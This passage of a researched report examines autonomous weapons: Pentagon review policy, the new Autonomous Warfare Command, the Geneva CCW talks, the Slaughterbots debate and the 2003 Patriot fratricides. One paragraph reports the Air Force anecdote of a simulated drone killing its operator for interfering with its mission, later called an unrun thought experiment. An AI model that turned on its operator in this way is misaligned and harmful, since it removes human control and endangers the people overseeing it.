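It is unclear how often weapons have gone through senior review. After the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense examined an earlier Pentagon statement and concluded that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for a senior review or those that did had received waivers. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported later that year that the department would not clarify the point. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described officials as "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons the process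 had covered, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review is strict or has never been used.

President Trump's June memorandum ordered an update to the 2023 text, but by early December 2026 it had not appeared and the 2023 text seemed to be still in force. The memorandum does indicate the update's direction. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it instructs that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and holds commanders at every level personally accountable for the department's obligations on AI. The memorandum also refers to removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

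Senator Gallego, a Democrat, quoted those words back to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter a week later (Gallego, 2026). He feared that a rushed update would shorten testing and lead to friendly fire. He also raised a risk that discussions of reliability often miss, which is that an enemy might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing an ally's civilians so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. If that is right, brittleness can harm the United States far more than missed targets would.

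### Why military speakers prefer the nearer problem

Officials who dismiss *Terminator* may believe what they say, but they also have reasons to steer the conversation towards reliability. Four of these reasons appear in their statements or can be inferred from their jobs.

Defense News' video report *How the myth of 'killer robots' challenges AI integration*, from about 2023, presents an expert's complaint that the Hollywood idea of military AI rising up against humanity makes people reluctant to adopt it. If "killer robots" means a machine revolt, as it does here, "myth" is a fair word for what the films show. If officers refuse a useful logistics program because of the Terminator films' Skynet, someone should explain to them that the two have little in common.

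But the myth explains little of the slow adoption of military AI. Steckler sorts the obstacles into eight groups, from technical limits and bureaucracy to industrial capacity and testing. Fear of a robot uprising is not one of them, though some of it might belong under culture or politics. He notes that the Army needed twelve years to replace its fitness test, a change that raised no such fear. He also thinks that carelessly handing lethal decisions to machines could discourage adoption, because soldiers' use of AI will depend on how much they trust it. Calling the worry a myth would do little to build that trust if the weapon is unreliable.

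Highnam told the reporters that the word "intelligence" in AI was unfortunate because of its "cultural baggage", and that he would rather talk about computers as partners, a relationship that depends on trust. O'Hanlon had put it to Selva that if the Pentagon developed such weapons in secret and the programme leaked, people would wonder whether it had "gone crazy". Selva responded by asking for the public debate early. Reassuring the public is an easier way to keep its trust, but a poor one if the weapons later appear.

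DARPA in particular has a reason to speak calmly, because it needs to recruit outside researchers. The agency runs no research laboratories and pays universities and companies to do the work. Highnam described a programme that could award researchers up to $1 million within 90 days of announcing a topic, and he was pleased at how many wanted to take part. Walker gave his interview the year Google employees protested against Project Maven. Neither man cited the protest as a reason for his choice of words, so any influence from recruitment is an inference, but a research director who needs computer scientists has an obvious interest in describing the work as human-machine partnership.

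The last and most respectable reason is responsibility. An official who signs for a weapon is accountable for what it does next year. If it shoots down a friendly aircraft, investigators will ask about the tests, the training and the controls, not his views on superintelligence, so it makes sense for him to worry about brittle image recognition first. But this focus on the near term can make him a weak guide to what a competitor will build in ten years, since nobody will hold him accountable for that.

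Not all of these motives favour playing down autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon also wants Congress to fund them. In the spring of 2026 it requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received roughly $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). The Pentagon can hardly ask for some 240 times as much money while telling Congress that autonomous weapons are science fiction. It can still call machines that rebel science fiction, and it has good reason to distinguish the two.

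### Officers and officials who expect the human to drop out

Some of Selva's colleagues were less sure than he was that the bright line would last. Scharre's slides quote Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asking in May 2016 how the United States would respond if competitors "go to Terminators" that turn out to make decisions faster, even if the decisions are bad. That August the Pentagon's head of acquisition, Frank Kendall, said that others were going to build such weapons and would not be "as constrained as we are". Both men treated the weapons as a serious prospect and doubted that an American policy against them would last if an enemy had no such policy.

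The fullest version of this argument from inside the military appeared at the Army War College in September 2024. Hill and Gerras (2024), in *Beyond Belief*, object to people who confuse "we should not do it" with "we cannot do it". They discuss what they call empowered military AI, a system that makes lethal decisions independently. They accept that such a system is frightening, and count eight factors that it meets out of the thirteen that one psychological list gives for why people fear a risk. But they write that fear is not evidence about what the technology can do.

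They give three reasons for expecting these systems. First, human judgment has biological limits, since people tire, forget and get emotional, while machines have no obvious limits of this kind. Second, plans to keep a human in the loop are unrealistic, because in a fast war decisions will pile up and commanders will take risky shortcuts to clear them. Third, America's rivals have strong motives to adopt them. Russia and China are short of young people to recruit, authoritarian rulers fear coups by their own soldiers, and both governments fear the United States. They quote Kendall, by then secretary of the Air Force, as saying, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose."

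The second reason is the best supported. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, on how many targets the military's Maven software could help process in a day. Image recognition raised the number from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and adding a large language model raised it to 5,000. At that rate, a new target comes up every 17 seconds around the clock. Many people share the work, but if one of them has to approve each target, that person is unlikely to give it much thought.

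Yet the same study gives reason to doubt that speed wins wars. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, but Steckler judges that this did not bring strategic success. If the main difficulty is knowing what a campaign should achieve, removing people from individual strikes will not solve it. Kendall's claim is strongest for air defence and duels between drones, where seconds decide the outcome. In these areas, the directive already exempts some defensive weapons from senior review.

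The claim about rivals shows only that countries such as Russia want robot soldiers. It doesn't show that they can solve technical problems such as image recognition in fog. Hill and Gerras also think that moral objections have a "dismal record" of stopping terrible weapons, although states did ban blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used them widely in battle. They still want limits on these systems, but they want the United States to build them first and then negotiate from a position of strength. Selva would have set the limits first. Selva, Hill and Gerras were much closer to one another than to Walker on whether the weapons were coming.

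### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, in a speech at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes its purpose as fusing and improving the military's drone operations. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, on a level with those that run American operations in Europe or the Pacific (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). A four-star officer would lead it. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) traces the plan to frustration with a purchasing system that cannot keep pace with technology. Two weeks later, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each service is to set up its own component.

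The idea had grown quickly since April, when Hegseth told a House committee only that he would soon announce a "sub-unified" command, one that sits beneath a combatant command. The same month, U.S. Southern Command, the regional headquarters for Latin America, created a separate body with almost the same name as Hegseth's, which it describes in *SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

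*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command in initial operation by 1 October. Creating a combatant command requires an act of Congress. If Congress does not pass one, according to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

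The memo commits the new command to less than its name suggests. The approved mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and an unmanned vehicle controlled by a pilot at a screen is not an autonomous weapon. The command could spend its whole budget on such drones and never field a weapon that chooses its own targets. The current directive would also bind the new commander. Combatant commanders may use these weapons only as approved, and may not modify them for use outside the exempt categories without specific permission.

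Still, the command makes it very difficult to keep claiming that policy rules out autonomous weapons. The directive never supported that claim, which left only Selva's assurance that military leaders were unwilling to cross the line, and he was describing the leaders of 2016. Their successors are setting up a four-star headquarters whose success will depend on how quickly it gets autonomous machines to the troops, and the officials who could slow it down work for the same secretary. A law would be harder to set aside, and in October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to put one into the annual defence bill.

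The rewritten directive will also need to state whether the Autonomous Warfare Command must submit its weapons for senior review. Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which would let it develop and buy equipment much as the Army or Navy does. The 2023 text lists who must test an autonomous weapon and submit it for review: the heads of the military departments, the commander of special operations forces and the directors of defence agencies. Officials wrote that list before the command existed.

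## The Geneva talks and the film Slaughterbots

General Selva asked in 2016 for an international debate about weapons that choose their own targets. Diplomats in Geneva had been holding one since May 2014 under the CCW, a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members held informal expert meetings for three years and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. Forecasts of when autonomous weapons would be feasible ranged from "now" to three decades away, even though this should have been easier to judge than Andrew Ng's case, which concerned machines that turn against people.

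### How far away the weapons were

In 2015 the CCW meeting invited Stuart Russell to speak as an AI expert, partly on whether anyone could build such weapons. Russell recalls in his 2022 essay that Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners insisted the weapons were 20 to 30 years away, for reasons he "could not fathom". His robotics colleagues told him "18 months, tops". He also quotes Britain's Ministry of Defence, without naming the document, as having said that some degree of autonomy was "probably achievable now" for some scenarios. When he presented his case again in November 2017, the Russian ambassador angrily asked why they were discussing science fiction, since such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

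The campaigners' documents were more careful than Russell remembers. Human Rights Watch (2012) attributed the estimate of 20 to 30 years to "some military and robotics experts", and its press release added that "some think even sooner". *Nobel Peace Laureates Call for Preemptive Ban on Autonomous Weapons*, the laureates' statement of May 2014 as published by an Irish campaign group, also mentioned experts who expected the weapons earlier. Still, both Human Rights Watch and the laureates put the longer estimate first.

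The table also includes a forecast from AI researchers' July 2015 open letter, as quoted in Elektor's *AI Experts Call for Ban on Autonomous Weapons* (2015).

| Who | When | Time until the weapons are possible | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts cited by Human Rights Watch | November 2012 | 20 to 30 years, or sooner | 2032 to 2042, or earlier |
| Experts cited by the Nobel laureates | May 2014 | 20 to 30 years, or sooner | 2034 to 2044, or earlier |
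| UK Ministry of Defence, according to Russell | By 2015 | "Probably achievable now" for some scenarios | Already possible |
| Robotics colleagues of Russell | About 2015 | 18 months at most | About the end of 2016 |
| AI researchers' open letter | July 2015 | "Years, not decades" | Well before 2035 |
| Russian ambassador, according to Russell | November 2017 | 25 or 30 years | 2042 to 2047 |

The estimates do not match the forecasters' politics. The British government opposed a treaty, but its defence ministry gave the shortest estimate. The people campaigning for a ban quoted one nearly as long as the Russian ambassador's, and Selva's scientists fell in between with about a decade. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS, who soon became the best-known critic of Russell's film, wrote in November 2017 that the technology for self-targeting machines "is coming" (CNAS 2017, extract).

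A long estimate can also support opposite conclusions. Human Rights Watch wanted to stop the weapons "before they show up in national arsenals", and 20 years would leave enough time to do it. The ambassador thought a similar delay made the discussion pointless. They disagreed about whether working on the problem that early could achieve anything.

The forecasts differ partly because the forecasters had different machines in mind. Human Rights Watch meant full autonomy, the ministry meant some autonomy in some settings, and the ambassador was responding to a film about palm-sized killer drones. If he meant any weapon that selects its own targets, a UN report on the use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya in 2020 suggests he was wrong within three years. He also ignored an announcement in his own country that year, noted by Scharre, that the Russian arms maker Kalashnikov was developing a "fully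 automated combat module" based on neural networks. If he meant the swarms in the film, the period he forecast will not end for another 16 to 21 years.

The 18-month estimate is harder to check because it concerned what engineers could build, not what armies would use. In 2015 Russell thought the parts already existed. Small quadcopters could fly through narrow windows, self-driving car software could track people, and remotely piloted drones already carried weapons. He later told Breaking Defense (2019) that drone researchers said they could build a machine to enter a building, find a particular person and kill them "as a class project". But a class project only has to work once, with its makers present. In July 2026 Choussat (2026) still described miniature autonomous weapons as a "looming arrival", and said most of the necessary technology was already in reconnaissance drones and semi-autonomous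 weapons. That is close to what Russell had said eleven years earlier, which suggests that combining the parts was harder than his colleagues expected, or that armies had other priorities.

### The open letter of July 2015

Russell's speech in 2015 made him popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and the British. He had hoped to persuade governments that cheap autonomous weapons would damage their own security, but the ambassadors he most needed to persuade apparently thought more about keeping their military lead. AI researchers who supported a treaty decided presentations were not enough, and that July they released their letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires.

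The letter described deploying autonomous weapons as "practically if not legally" feasible within years and called them the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. NDTV's *New report calls for ban on killer robots amid UN meeting* quotes the letter's main argument, that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pressed ahead. The letter asked the United Nations to ban "offensive" autonomous weapons, wording that left room for defensive guns such as the Phalanx.

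More than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed the letter when it appeared. *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer, 2016) puts the number above 3,000 by October 2016, and Russell gives a final count of 4,667, along with nearly 27,000 people from outside the field. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak got most of the attention. *The serious stuff* (Cobb, 2017) also lists presidents of AI societies and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, with 21 of his colleagues.

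These signatures are better evidence of what researchers wanted than of when autonomous weapons would arrive, because someone could support the ban and still think "years, not decades" was too short an estimate. AI researchers also have no special knowledge of what armies will buy. But the letter shows that thousands of people in the field already saw autonomous weapons as a present concern.

Evan Ackerman, a writer at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, was the quickest to object. He accepted that armed robots were feasible but doubted that a ban would work. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* summarises his argument that nobody could stop the robots from arriving, so people should ask whether they might fight better than armed humans and cause fewer casualties.

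American and British delegates made a similar case in Geneva, saying that automated target identification could reduce the risk to civilians. Russell replies that this assumes armies would use autonomous weapons just as they use piloted drones. More frequent strikes could outweigh the gain in accuracy. If each strike killed half as many civilians, but the new weapons were cheap enough that armies carried out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths would rise by 50%.

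### A film to replace the Terminator

Russell wanted to give the public a more realistic picture of autonomous weapons than the Terminator. He made the short film *Slaughterbots* with money from the Future of Life Institute and help from the effects company Space Digital, and showed it in Geneva during the expert group's first meeting in November 2017.

In one of the film's two storylines, the head of a fictional arms company demonstrates a palm-sized quadcopter that recognises a face, flies up to the person's forehead and sets off a small explosive charge. He says that $25 million buys enough of them to kill half a city. In the other, unknown attackers use these drones to kill members of the US Congress and university students. Russell then appears and says that the film shows the result of integrating and miniaturising technologies "that we already have".

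Many of Russell's AI colleagues thought the film's sales pitch was real. Callender (2017), in *Why the Effort to Ban 'Killer Robots' in Warfare Is Misguided*, called the film "sensationalist". The film had millions of views, and Russell says stills from it gradually replaced Terminators in press illustrations. To that extent, it did what he wanted, which was to move attention from a machine revolt to weapons.

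The explosive charge in the film was realistic. Russell had calculated that three grams of explosive could kill a person at close range, and in April 2018 a Swiss government robotics centre tested a charge of that size on a model head and judged the chances of survival to be very small. The test did not show whether a drone could find or reach its victim, and the drones in the film coordinate with one another in ways that no drones could in 2017.

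### What Scharre objected to

Scharre had led the working group behind the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. He answered the film in IEEE Spectrum on 22 December 2017 with *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'*. He wrote that the film works well as propaganda but "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban, and he called the future it shows "very much science fiction".

The Russian ambassador had used nearly the same words a month earlier, but he was denying that anyone could build the weapons. Scharre was not. According to extracts in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), he thought the technology for turning hobbyist drones into crude autonomous weapons was already "too ubiquitous to stop". He objected to four assumptions about people and governments:

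- Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre said these ranged from "questionable, at best" to "completely fanciful". Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in the same magazine in January 2018. The blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes their article at length.

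### Mass production and mass destruction

Russell and his co-authors argued that mass production had already begun. The American Switchblade, a drone with a wingspan of 0.6 metres that carries a warhead for use against people, was in production, along with a launcher for several at once. It still needed a radio link to its operator, but a Pentagon programme called CODE aimed to make drones work with only intermittent contact. In 2016 three fighter aircraft had released 103 small Perdix drones that flew as a swarm. The drones were unarmed, but Russell and his co-authors found it hard to see why anyone would need so many just for reconnaissance.

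That last inference is weak, because a swarm could also jam radars or act as decoys. The Switchblade is a better example, although it is much larger than the drones in the film. Scharre could hardly deny that armies wanted numbers, because he had predicted in 2014 that robotic forces would fight as a swarm "with greater mass" (quoted in The Nation, 2024). He disputed that governments would build micro-drones to massacre civilians. The reply's answer was that a buyer can easily turn an anti-personnel weapon on civilians, whatever its maker intended.

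The war in Ukraine has proved each side partly right. Both armies use huge numbers of small armed drones, so Russell and his colleagues were right that production would grow and prices would fall. But governments bought the drones to attack soldiers and vehicles, and people still pilot most of them. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that even activists see only "select instances" of drones that strike independently.

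Autonomy matters because it could let a handful of people launch 10,000 drones at once. Piloted drones each need a person's attention, so the same attack would take thousands of pilots. The reply calls the potential for mass destruction "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy". But autonomy removes only the shortage of pilots. The attacker must still buy the drones, bring them within range, give them usable descriptions of their targets and get them past any defences. Russell assumes that none of these steps limits the attack when he describes a million drones in one shipping container.

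Some military writers also accept the label "weapons of mass destruction", but for a nearly opposite reason. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that armed, fully autonomous swarms should be classed this way partly because they cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Russell fears a swarm that distinguishes people well enough to kill, for instance, every male in a city aged between 12 and 60. Human Rights Watch had based much of its original case on the weapons' poor ability to tell soldiers from civilians, and Scharre pointed out that it was not clear whether a ban would cover the drones in the film, since they are "fairly discriminate". His objection applies to a ban on indiscriminate weapons, but a rule against any weapon that picks its own human targets would cover the drones.

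A participant in the online discussion *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* suggests that a government might want a weapon for killing a city's inhabitants as a deterrent, a motive that the Switchblade and Perdix examples do not provide. The commenter argues that a nuclear bomb is the only other weapon that could fit in a shipping container and threaten a meaningful fraction of a major city, so drones might appeal to states that have no bomb. This is speculation, but anyone defending Scharre's objection has to address it, because a government could have this motive without wanting to carry out the attack.

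### Nets, jammers and the Blitz

The film presents the drones as impossible to defend against. Scharre called that a "farce", because the American government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and ensnare small drones, and something as simple as chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. The film does show larger drones blasting holes in walls for the small ones to fly through, but Scharre answered that defenders could use several layers of protection.

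Russell and his co-authors asked only whether people should have complete confidence that governments would quickly develop cheap defences over wide areas. They did not repeat the film's claim. Their example was the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. Britain had strong reasons to stop the bombers, but by their account its countermeasures were at most 1.5 per cent effective after nine months and 40,000 sorties. The comparison is good evidence that motivation doesn't guarantee a quick defence, but nine months is also a short time to develop one.

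Scharre was right about the wire. Soldiers in Ukraine now hang netting over supply roads to catch drones, though many still get through. His remark about jamming now looks weaker. A jammer cuts the link between drone and pilot, but an autonomous drone does not need that link to choose its target. Jamming, one of the cheapest defences against today's drones, would therefore do much less against the weapons in the film.

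A partial defence is also inadequate against a large swarm. If a city stopped 90 per cent of 10,000 drones, the remaining 1,000 could still kill hundreds of people. A city, unlike a base, cannot put nets over everything that matters. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who also develops low-cost autonomous drones, accepts that defences are possible but calls them a hard research problem. He wants governments to pay for many small projects now, so that they can produce the successful ones quickly later, "because I fear the slaughterbots are coming".

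Eight years after the exchange, *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), an Australian study of drones and domestic extremism, recommended the layered approach that Scharre had described and found that existing domestic defences did not match the threat. Scharre was right about the kind of defence that would work, but too ready to assume that governments would build it.

### Terrorists and the black market

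Scharre thought that governments could keep terrorists from getting military-grade swarms, but not from building crude weapons themselves, just as they cannot stop someone from driving a car into a crowd. The reply, which was mostly about money, predicted that mass-produced micro-drones would cost less than AK-47 rifles and noted that the Islamic State group had an estimated budget of $2 billion in 2015, "probably enough to buy millions of weapons".

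The arithmetic is correct if a drone costs less than $1,000 and the group spends its money on nothing else. But the claim also depends on the drones being "available on the black market", and Scharre disputed that they would be. A group with $2 billion could also have bought modern fighter aircraft if anyone had been willing to sell them. Small drones would be much easier to smuggle than aircraft, so some would probably reach the black market, but Russell and his colleagues' argument requires thousands or millions to do so.

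They made a better point about who gains from autonomy. A state can already attack on a large scale with tanks, aircraft and tens of thousands of soldiers, but a small group lacks the people to do so. Autonomous weapons would therefore strengthen small groups more than states, which gives powerful countries in particular a reason to want a ban.

Scharre closed the exchange in February 2018 with *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*. Non-state groups had just attacked a Russian air base in Syria with 13 home-made drones and a Saudi tanker in the Red Sea with three remote-controlled boats. Scharre expected more attacks like these, on a larger scale, with greater autonomy and eventually with swarms, but he thought it unlikely that non-state groups could cause mass destruction this way.

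Paterson and Khalil report that the number of violent extremist plots involving drones did rise sharply over the five years to 2026. Their finding covers plots as well as attacks, and it provides little information about autonomy. Nothing on the scale of the film seems to have followed, which so far supports Scharre's view. In 2020, a sceptic commenting on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* had already pointed to the three years since the film to question the claim that such weapons were cheap and feasible. However, a few years without such an attack are only modest evidence against the risk, since it would need to happen only once.

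### Agreement about machines, disagreement about institutions

In the closing article, Scharre wrote that people can agree on what is technologically feasible and still disagree about how it will play out. In an extract from CNAS, he traces such differences to politics and "how human institutions react to technology" as much as to the science. This is mostly a fair account of the exchange, although the quality of defences is partly an engineering question. According to the introduction to a talk on *Army of None* (2018), Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, the technology for a drone that finds and attacks the enemy without permission was not there yet "but it will be very soon". That puts him closer to the open letter than to the Russian ambassador, and quoting him to show that killer robots are far away misreads him.

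The two sides also disagreed about treaties. Scharre argued that a ban would not stop terrorists from making crude weapons, while the reply called his claim that a ban would be ineffective or counterproductive "inconsistent with the historical record". Russell's favourite precedent is biological weapons. American scientists warned President Johnson in 1966 that these would become cheap and widespread, and President Nixon renounced them in 1969 because he had come to believe they would reduce American security. The two arguments are compatible, because a ban could prevent the mass production on which the film's scenario depends without stopping a hobbyist from fitting explosive to a quadcopter.

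In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston to look for a compromise. They considered a limited ban that would set a minimum weight and explosive payload, which would rule out small anti-personnel drones but allow autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. Their model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams. Russell thought a limited ban would be better than nothing, but worried that it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill, and that manufacturers would keep pressing for smaller weapons.

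### What states decided in November 2026

The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. In 2023 they told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair drafted these elements, and delegates revised the draft at each session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and by September 2026 more than 70 states agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

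Two months later the CCW held its Seventh Review Conference, where its members could authorise negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a binding protocol. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents.

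*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed on the last night of the talks. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but he gives the successive drafts in detail. On Friday supporters of a treaty were still asking for a protocol. They gave that up in stages, and at about two on Saturday morning the proposal on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The Russian delegation reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

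On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Tegmark complained that states had agreed merely to talk for a fourteenth year. The change from the 2023 mandate is small but real, because the experts must now write the instrument itself, not just a set of elements for one.

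States will decide whether that instrument is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the experts finish drafting it. They did not commit to prohibiting any weapon. Decisions still require consensus, so the United States or Russia could accept two years of work and then refuse to make the result binding.

Russia's position on a treaty was the same as in 2017, when its ambassador told Russell that the weapons were decades away, but its stated reasons had changed. In 2026, Jurist reports, Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war govern autonomous technologies, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Of the four grounds for discounting, Russia had moved from feasibility to policy. Supporters of binding rules reply that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind.

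Supporters of a treaty can also pursue one outside the CCW. Russell predicted in 2022 that the matter would go to the UN General Assembly, where one country cannot block progress, and Løvold now thinks that states serious about the problem must look beyond the CCW. Governments negotiated a strong treaty on anti-personnel landmines outside the CCW, but the United States and Russia never joined it.

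## Reliability failures in military AI

By late 2026, diplomats in Geneva had spent twelve years discussing weapons that some of them called science fiction. Practitioners who would rather discuss reliability can point to systems that armies already use and to mistaken killings to which those systems contributed.

There is much less evidence for stories of machines that turn on people. In May 2023 Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, seemed to tell a London conference about a simulation in which a drone killed its operator for interfering with its mission. The story spread widely. According to Undark's *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, Hamilton soon explained that the simulation was a thought experiment nobody had run, although he still called the result a "plausible outcome".

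### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's directive. Engineers programmed its criteria for recognising targets, and General Selva would have called it robotic rather than intelligent, but its failures are better documented than those of most weapons of this kind.

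The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) thinks it made sense to let the computer control the battle there. But the Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and mistakes are easier to make. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied the system since the late 1970s, worked on early studies that found its software too "brittle" to use automatically against aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to. After crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to trust it, shortened training and staffed the batteries with less experienced people. Hawley warned of the consequences in a 1992 paper.

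On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and the navigator. The battery's screen had shown an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at the Patriot crew. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains why. The software classified objects partly by their flight path, and the descending Tornado met its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were broad enough to cover such missiles from all over the world, most of which Iraq did not have. The battery also sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, most likely because its IFF equipment had lost power without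 setting off a cockpit warning.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them the aircraft was friendly. The Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. They fired within their rules of engagement. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

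As a precaution, commanders then had batteries put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This contributed to the next accident. On 2 April, by Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

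The official account differs from Hawley's, in which nobody decided to fire. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's finding that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, and that the command centre then ordered two launches. Each report had made the operators "increasingly confident" in the others, though agreement between two radars of the same design running the same software is poor corroboration. Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted, while Hawley recalls an Army board recommending a reprimand for the officer, which he thought unfair.

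The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, found three general shortfalls. The IFF system had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence systems barely shared information with one another. And the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, which the crews did not face in Iraq. The panel still judged the missile defence a "substantial success". The Patriots had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, and none did any damage.

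### Why rare targets produce false alarms

A weapon can receive both verdicts in the same month because real targets are rare. During the 30-day campaign, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties and engaged enemy missiles nine times. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each real target, and even a very low error rate will produce some mistakes across so many flights.

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects, 100 of which are real targets. If it finds 95 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other objects, it will flag 95 targets and 495 objects that are not targets.

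| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other objects | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Of the detector's 590 alarms, 95 are correct (16 per cent), so a commander who attacked everything it flagged would be wrong about five times out of six. Its maker could still truthfully advertise 95 per cent accuracy, because the detector classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 objects correctly. A detector that never flagged anything would score 99 per cent on the same measure, because only 100 of the objects are targets.

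Cutting the rate at which the detector flags innocent objects would improve the result most. If that rate fell to 0.5 per cent, there would be about 50 false alarms, and 66 per cent of all alarms would be correct. Detecting the five targets it misses would hardly change that percentage. The percentage also depends on how common targets are where the detector is used. With 1,000 real targets among the 10,000 objects, the original detector would produce 950 true alarms and 450 false ones, so 68 per cent would be correct. A detector tested on a range with many tanks will therefore seem more reliable than it would be in a place with few.

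In Iraq, Patriots wrongly engaged allied aircraft twice in 41,000 sorties, or about once in 20,000, an error rate few detectors of any kind match. But they made only eleven engagements in total, so 18 per cent were wrongful. The comparison is rough, because many sorties never came near a Patriot and others came within range of several, and on Hawley's account the second error began with a false track rather than a misidentified aircraft. It still explains why a system can look very safe when errors are counted per sortie but alarming when they are counted per engagement.

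### A target recogniser that was confidently wrong

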